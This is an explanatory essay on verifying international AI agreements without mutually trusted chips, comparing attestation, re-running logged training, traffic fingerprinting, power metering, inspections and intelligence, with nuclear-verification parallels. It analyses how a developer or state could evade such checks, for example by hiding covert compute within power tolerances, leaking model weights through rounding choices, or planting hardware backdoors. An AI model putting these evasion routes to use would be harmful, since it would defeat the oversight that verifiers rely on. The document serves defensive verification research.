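Chips from a third country could be a compromise, since their maker might have little to gain from helping either rival cheat. The prover would still have to worry that the third country might spy on it or shut down its chips, and each side would have to ask whether that country's government could resist pressure from the other side. O'Gara and colleagues note that most of the key companies in the AI chip supply chain are in countries allied with the United States, including the foundry TSMC, the designer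 Nvidia and the equipment maker ASML. China would be unlikely to regard them as neutral.

The Swiss company Crypto AG secretly had American and West German owners, which shows the risk of relying on a supplier's nationality. A third-country supplier would have to offer the same evidence as any other, such as a published design, observers in the factory and random samples for both sides to inspect, and its nationality would matter less if it did.

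Many chips do not fit neatly into one of these cases. Nvidia designs its AI chips in the United States, TSMC makes most of them in Taiwan, and other companies supply the memory and the management controllers. A verifier may trust the designer of the AI chip but not the firm that wrote the controller's firmware. The verifier should therefore ask who could have altered the part that produces the evidence.

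### Which claims need trusted hardware

A verifier needs trustworthy hardware when the only evidence for a claim is a report from inside the machine. If the developer will not let anyone repeat the job, attestation reports are usually the only evidence of which software a chip loaded. The same is true of the claim that a model in memory stayed unchanged while answering users, and of the score on a confidential test where the developer hides its model and the verifier hides its questions.

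Promises about the future also depend on trusted hardware. A developer might promise that a model will never leave a certain group of chips, or that the chips will block forbidden training runs. Records of past behaviour cannot show that such a promise will be kept, so the verifier has to trust the mechanism that enforces it.

A verifier can check other claims without trusting the developer's chips. It can count the servers in a known building, measure how much electricity they use, or repeat part of a recorded job on its own computers. These checks also need equipment, but the verifier can bring its own and choose something much simpler than an AI chip. A timed location check still requires some trust in the developer's chip, because it works only if the signing key has not left the chip.

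Checking claims about total computing power also depends partly on chips and partly on other evidence. Guarantee processors could count the calculations in each declared job, but finding undeclared chips requires inspections, purchase records or intelligence. Even a trusted chip cannot verify some claims. Petrie and colleagues give the example of a model that searches software for flaws. Its calculations can be the same whether the user wants to repair the flaws or exploit them.

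Attestation therefore relies on hardware made by one side or its ally, as do flexible guarantees, largely, unless both sides help to build them, but AI verification as a whole does not. Governments worry most about the claim that a rival is not secretly training a more powerful model. The chips' own reports would help to check that claim but could not be sufficient even if everyone trusted them, because the secret training might take place on chips that send no reports.

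## Ways to verify AI activity without trusting the chips

The argument against verification holds only if no independent check can make up for hardware that one side distrusts. Nuclear inspectors faced a similar problem decades ago, when they needed electronic instruments to examine warheads but each side suspected any instrument the other had handled.

### The nuclear precedent

A treaty on dismantling warheads needs a way to confirm that the object in a container is a real warhead. Warheads emit gamma rays and neutrons that a detector can recognise, but a full measurement would also reveal design secrets. Since the early 1990s, researchers have tried to solve this with information barriers, which analyse the secret measurement internally and show only whether the object passed.

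*Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (Kütt and Glaser, 2019) explains that the host and the inspector must trust the same device for different reasons. The host fears that it will leak secrets, and ruling this out is called certification. The inspector fears a false result, perhaps because a hidden switch lets the host turn a fail into a pass, and ruling that out is called authentication. The two aims conflict after the measurement, when the inspector may want to take the device apart but the host has good reason not to hand over a machine that has held secret data.

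Choosing the equipment at random reduces this conflict. Suppose the host supplies ten identical devices. Before any of them goes near a warhead, the inspector picks one for the measurement and another to take home and dismantle. If the host rigged all ten, a good examination would expose it. The host's best plan is to rig five, which gives it a 28 per cent chance that a rigged device makes the measurement while the inspector dismantles a clean one. If the inspector dismantles all nine unused devices, the host's best chance falls to 10 per cent. But random choice is useful only if the examination can find the hidden switch, and most information barriers, such as an American design that ran Windows XP, have been too complicated for that.

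Kütt and Glaser built their warhead detector around an Apple IIe computer and its MOS 6502 processor, a 1970s design with about 4,200 transistors. The chip's makers could hardly have planned a hidden function for a detector that nobody had yet designed. The chip is also so slow that it would be very difficult to hide a useful backdoor in its software. Enthusiasts have photographed the chip and reconstructed its entire circuit, so inspectors would have a reference to compare it with.

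The detector counts gamma rays at different energies and sorts them into 12 groups. It then compares each count M with the count T from a trusted reference warhead:

χ² = Σ (Mᵢ − Tᵢ)² / Tᵢ

A large χ² means the objects differ, and the two sides would negotiate the limit in advance. In tests with ordinary radioactive sources, the prototype detected subtle differences in two to three minutes.

The chip's age doesn't fully solve the problem, because a company still manufactures the 6502 and an inspector would have to confirm that a particular chip was really old. The prototype also needed newer parts, including a commercial high-voltage module, though Kütt and Glaser say simple components could replace it. They wrote in 2019 that almost 30 years of research had produced no widely accepted information barrier. *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (2024) tests a way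 of authenticating a detector by running it with many different settings. *Reconstructions of Single Pixel X-Ray Transforms with Applications in Nuclear-Disarmament Verification* (2026) studies another way of authenticating warheads, and notes that New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, has expired.

Arms control nevertheless has a good verification record, because most treaties did not require anyone to look inside a warhead. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reports that the United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, counted each other's missiles with satellites and on-site inspections that mostly involved simple measurements. The strongest systems for arms limits, non-proliferation and test bans have had no known major failures. Weaker systems failed when international inspectors concentrated on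 declared nuclear sites and repeatedly missed undeclared ones, and Iraq came close to building a weapon.

Counting AI chips in a known building resembles counting missiles. Finding out what the chips have computed is closer to authenticating a warhead, because both require processing secret evidence electronically. The record of nuclear verification is therefore encouraging for counting chips, but much less so for checking what they computed.

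### Re-running logged work

A verifier can check what chips have computed, without relying on the chips' own reports, by repeating some of the work. During a training run, the developer saves the model's state at regular intervals and gives the verifier a hash of each saved state. The hashes reveal nothing useful about the model, but they stop the developer from changing the saved states later. The verifier then picks segments of the run at random. For each one, the developer provides the starting state, data and code, and the verifier reruns the segment to see whether it ends in the state the developer saved.

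Suppose a developer logs a run in 10,000 segments and 50 of them are false. Rechecking 600 segments at random gives about a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one false segment. If only one segment is false, the chance of catching it falls to 6 per cent. If the original run used 10,000 chips for 90 days, rechecking 600 segments would take 1,000 similar chips 54 days.

The developer will not send its model and data to a rival's ordinary data centre, so Baker and colleagues propose a "trusted cluster", a small data centre that each side secures against the other. The verifier supplies the computers, whose chips it has to trust, and runs them in an inner room. The developer, or someone it trusts, controls the outer room, blocks radio signals, supervises the operators and checks that nobody leaves with stored data. The developer has to trust the walls and guards to protect its model and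 data.

Even with perfect chips, re-running can miss cheating. A dishonest developer might forge a log of a training run that never took place, and Baker and colleagues say catching such forgeries requires further tests. The log could also be accurate but leave out other work the developer did.

A more ordinary problem is that untampered computers can get different results from the same calculation. Computers round their results, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. If a chip keeps three significant figures, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which it rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which it rounds to 101. Different chips divide large sums among their circuits differently, so they can add the same numbers in a different order. In training, each step starts from the result of the previous one,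 so small differences can grow. When a language model writes text, a tiny difference can change one word and then everything that follows.

The verifier can accept results that are nearly the same, but a cheat can exploit that tolerance. Alternatively, both sides can fix every detail that affects rounding so that their results match exactly. *EigenAI* (2026) describes a service that gets exactly repeatable answers from AI models by tying each job to one type of chip, such as Nvidia's H100. Exact repetition is easiest on the same type of chip the developer uses, which may be the type the verifier distrusts.

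Zero-knowledge proofs could remove the need to trust the chips. The developer proves that a computation was correct without revealing the model, and the verifier can check the proof on any computer. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) favours these proofs because they do not depend on trusted hardware, but treats the computation they require as the main problem. Cheating is also still possible, since recent work has found that a "hollow" model can pass some proofs about a model's answers with little computation.

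### Recording network traffic

Another approach is to record what enters and leaves a data centre. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) describes a gateway through which every outside connection would have to pass. The gateway would compute hashes of the traffic and send only these to the verifier. The verifier could later choose any hash and ask the developer to produce the matching data and show which declared work it came from. The proposal builds on the idea of "digital perimeters" from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's 2025 report on verification.

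The design does not need a processor that both sides trust. Optical splitters divide the light in a fibre cable, so each side receives a copy of what the other side's equipment sends. The developer can check that the verifier receives only hashes, and the verifier can check that the developer has not altered them.

Network messages also contain arbitrary numbers that could hide a secret message, so the gateway replaces them. Whoever chose the replacements could hide a message too, so the two sides generate them jointly. Each side's device commits to a random number before seeing the other's, and the gateway combines the two so that neither side can control the result.

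Both sides must still trust the optical parts and their own processors. The verifier must also be sure that data can't leave the building another way, such as through a hidden radio or signals on the power line. Cankaya and colleagues leave that problem to physical monitoring.

Rounding creates a bigger weakness. If the verifier accepts small differences when it re-runs a model's answers, the developer can choose among the acceptable answers to send a hidden message. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this message can carry about 0.1 bits per token (a word or part of a word). At that rate, a cluster of 200,000 chips, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, could leak 40 million bits a second, enough to transmit a one-terabyte model in under three days. This is the worst case, in which every chip is fully occupied and the developer controls all the answers. Exactly repeatable computation would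 remove this weakness.

The gateway also can't detect secret work whose results stay inside the building. Recording the traffic between chips would reveal much more, but Baker and colleagues warn that the most thorough version would require redesigning the networking hardware next to the chips. Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting the traffic instead. Inspectors could allow fast connections within groups of, for example, 128 chips and only slow ones between groups. The slow connections could carry text from a finished model but not the much larger volume of data that chips exchange during a big training run.

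This method needs physical access but no access to the developer's code, and Scher and Thiergart think minor changes to existing equipment would be enough. But it works only while training needs far more communication than ordinary use. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, says this is true of 2025 algorithms and calls for flexibility in case verification methods stop working.

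### Measuring power

Every calculation uses energy, so metering a data centre's power supply should limit how much secret work the chips can do. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tested how tight that limit is on Nvidia's A100, an AI chip from 2020. In the number format the paper assumed for the declared work, one operation used between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), depending mostly on the numbers involved. A cheat can run its declared work at the low end of this range, but the verifier has to allow for the high end, so the cheat can use the difference for hidden work.

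Let h be the share of the chip's capacity that the declared work uses. The most hidden work the meter could miss, as a share of the same capacity, is:

β(h) = min[s × h + b, γ × (1 − h)]

The first limit is energy. Here s is about 2.14, the gap of 1.09 picojoules divided by 0.51 picojoules, the least energy a hidden operation can use. The smaller term b, about 0.26, allows for uncertainty in the power the chip uses for anything other than calculation. The second limit is the time left over on the chip. Hidden work can use a simpler number format that runs twice as fast, so γ is 2.

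More declared work lets a cheat disguise more energy use but leaves less chip time for hidden work. The two limits meet when h is about 0.42 and β is 1.16, so the meter cannot rule out hidden work equal to 116 per cent of what the chip could do in the declared format. This is a worst case, and real schedules might never reach it. The cheating schedules that Kimpson and colleagues ran hid up to 41 per cent.

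If the verifier uses the meter and also re-runs the declared work, the worst case falls to 34 per cent, but only if the verifier knows the chips' clock speed during the work. Otherwise it stays at about 100 per cent. Nobody yet has a deployable way to observe the clock speed from outside. If the verifier can also assume that the hidden work resembles a real language model's and that the chip is never cold and idle, the worst case falls to 5.9 per cent.

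These figures come from the built-in energy counters of individual chips. In practice, a verifier would use an outside meter, which would be less precise because it also records cooling and conversion losses. Kimpson and colleagues do not extend the result to a whole data centre. A meter is still useful because it can be simple and both sides can inspect it, but its readings alone are weak evidence that a developer is hiding nothing.

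### Inspections, interviews and intelligence

Inspectors can visit a data centre, count its chips and install cameras to show whether any are removed. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates this method as deployable now, but labour-intensive and unable to monitor continuously. The strictest audits, with short-notice visits and destructive testing of sample hardware, are not yet feasible, according to research it cites. Scher and Thiergart expect that physical access can often substitute for technology that doesn't exist yet.

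Inspectors need to know where the data centres are. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests looking for secret ones with satellite and infrared images, electricity data, customs records and financial intelligence. It also describes how a government might defeat each method, by building underground, releasing the heat into a large body of water, putting the data centre inside a power plant or buying chips through shell companies. Doing all of this at once would be expensive and involve more people, any of whom might reveal the secret.

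Baker and colleagues count 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, excluding its Microsoft partners, and 1,254 to Google's first Gemini models. A large violation could involve a similar number of people. Inspectors could interview staff regularly and look for inconsistencies, and a formal programme could protect and pay those who report violations. Wasil and colleagues point to the American programme for reporting securities fraud, which paid three people $83 million for information about the bank Merrill Lynch. That example is only modestly encouraging, because an engineer who reported a secret state project to a foreign government would be in much greater danger than those three.

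There may also be fewer possible witnesses as AI systems take over more of the engineering. A government could restrict a violation to a small, loyal team, although Baker and colleagues expect that some people, such as managers and data-centre builders, would still be involved.

Intelligence agencies can look for violations without the other side's permission. The International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of nuclear violations from national intelligence agencies. But a government may be unwilling to publish such evidence, and a third country may not believe it.

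| Method | What the verifier must still trust | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Re-running logged work | The chips in the trusted cluster | Work the developer never logged |
| Recording outside traffic | Its own processor, and that there is no other way out | Secret work whose results stay inside |
| Measuring power | The meter, and that no other supply exists | Hidden work that uses little energy |
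| Inspections | That it knows all the sites | What the chips compute |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | That staff can speak freely | Violations by a small, loyal team |
| National intelligence | Its own sources | Activities the other side conceals well |

### If every chip supplier is suspect

Re-running logged work is the only method that checks the developer's computations directly, but it needs a data centre full of chips. Scher and Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American AI safety organisation, call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order". Rivals may not have a chip supplier they both accept, even in a third country.

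The trusted cluster partly avoids this problem because the two sides don't have to trust the chips for the same purpose. An American verifier could use American chips, which it has the least reason to suspect of falsifying results. The Chinese developer would mainly fear that the chips could leak its model, which isolating the cluster can prevent. If only a yes or no leaves the building for each of 600 segments, the results carry at most 600 bits, while a one-terabyte model contains eight trillion. Isolation would also block a remote shutdown command. A timer could still stop the chips, but that wouldn't interrupt the developer's own business, which runs elsewhere.

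Isolation protects the verifier less if the verifier has to use chips from the developer's side, because the files for each segment come from the developer and could contain a trigger for a hidden function in the chips. That function would have to make a false segment end in exactly the state the developer logged, so it would need that state, or the data the developer really used, to be hidden in the files. The verifier can make this harder by keeping the logged result on a separate computer and comparing the results there. The attack would still be possible, but it is much more demanding than making a chip sign a false report.

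The developer might also worry that the verifier's chips could produce a false mismatch, making an accurate log look like evidence of a violation. Running the same segment on chips from several makers would help with both this worry and the verifier's doubts. If the cluster contained Nvidia and Huawei chips, deceiving both sides would require hidden functions in both types to produce the same false result, even though their makers answer to rival governments. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* says that such a check needs only one honest provider among several. The chips could still share a weakness if their design software or memory came from the same supplier.

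Chips from different makers are unlikely to agree exactly because of rounding, which makes their results harder to compare. Baker and colleagues accept this limitation. Converting the developer's code to run on the verifier's hardware would force a hidden function's output to stay close to the correct result, but not to match it exactly. This seems good enough to expose a segment whose data or model is substantially false, but it is weaker against a cheat who needs only a small change.

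If the two sides could make results exactly repeatable on chips from different makers, they could also settle disagreements with a simple referee. When two chips give different results for a long computation, the referee compares their results at the halfway point to find which half contains the first difference. It then does the same with that half, and so on. After 14 rounds it can find the first step that differs among 10,000, and it has to recompute only that step.

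The referee could use a chip that both sides understand, even a slow one. An expert told Baker and colleagues that imitating an AI chip on other hardware costs about 10,000 times as much as using the real one. At that rate, imitating one segment of the 10,000-segment run would cost as much as the entire original run. Imitating a one-millisecond step, however, would take only about ten seconds on equipment of similar cost. The idea is promising, but no one appears to have publicly shown different makers' AI chips agreeing exactly throughout a large training run.

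Old chips could not re-run the segments. The 6502 in Kütt and Glaser's detector runs at one million cycles a second and handles eight bits at a time. Chips like it could read a meter or compare two hashes. Somewhat newer chips whose features are still large enough for a laboratory to inspect could do more. The argument from age is also weaker for AI chips, because one from 2022 might already contain a general-purpose backdoor like the one King and colleagues built. The chip's makers could have added such a backdoor without foreseeing the treaty.

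### Whether the layers would fail together

Baker and colleagues do not expect any single method to be enough. They divide verification into four tasks: confirming that declared work took place as described, confirming that it followed the rules, ruling out other work on known chips, and ruling out secret clusters. A cheat needs to defeat only the weakest set of checks. Baker and colleagues argue that each of their six layers, if fully developed, could cover all four tasks, so if one failed, the others would still be in place.

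The value of using several layers depends on whether they fail independently. If three layers each have a 60 per cent chance of catching a violation and fail independently, the chance that at least one catches it is 94 per cent. If two of them always fail together, the chance falls to 84 per cent, and if all three do, it falls to 60 per cent.

The technical layers are not fully independent. The power measurements of Kimpson and colleagues are useful only if someone also re-runs the declared work, and Cankaya and colleagues need a secure facility to check the data behind their hashes. A hidden function in the trusted cluster's chips could therefore weaken both layers at once. Interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence do not depend on those chips and might reveal an attempt to rig the chips. A determined government could still both silence its staff and obstruct inspectors, though the obstruction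 would be a warning.

The premise that no independent check can help is therefore too strong. A secret training run on the scale of the largest AI models would need thousands of chips, a lot of electricity and probably many people, and a verifier could look for all of these without relying on the chips' own reports. The premise is more convincing for small violations, such as one altered answer or a few undeclared chips. It may also hold for some uses of finished models. The 2025 draft treaty says that verifying whether someone is creating a new AI system is much easier than verifying that an existing one is not doing dangerous work, and that it is unclear how difficult monitoring such work would be.

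### Cost and preparation time

Inspections and interviews could start soonest. Baker roughly estimated that inspecting large AI data centres would cost about the same as, or less than, the inspections states have accepted to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons. The estimate includes interruptions to work and funding for inspections, but not new security features in the chips.

The technical methods need more time. Scher and Thiergart wrote in 2024 that most of the methods they reviewed would take years of research, and listed mutually trusted data centres among the projects that must start early. Baker and colleagues say the most precise monitoring might need a sensor or network tap for every AI chip, which would mean millions of devices. One sensor per server rack would be cheaper but less precise. Retrofitting sensors or taps would still avoid the cost of replacing insecure chips, which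 would be $120 billion for four million chips at $30,000 each.

Funding has been tiny by comparison. Baker and colleagues identified $4.1 million in grants for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees in 2024, and between $2 million and $10 million expected for a wider group of hardware mechanisms in 2025. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration of the traffic gateway to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, plus a smaller sum for parts. So far they have run only a software simulation, at about 39 million bits a second, while a typical connection at the edge of a data centre carries 100 billion.

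Governments would not have to wait for every method to be ready. Baker points out that all the strongest nuclear verification systems grew out of weaker ones. The United States and the Soviet Union, for example, agreed to inspections of their intermediate-range missiles before their long-range ones.
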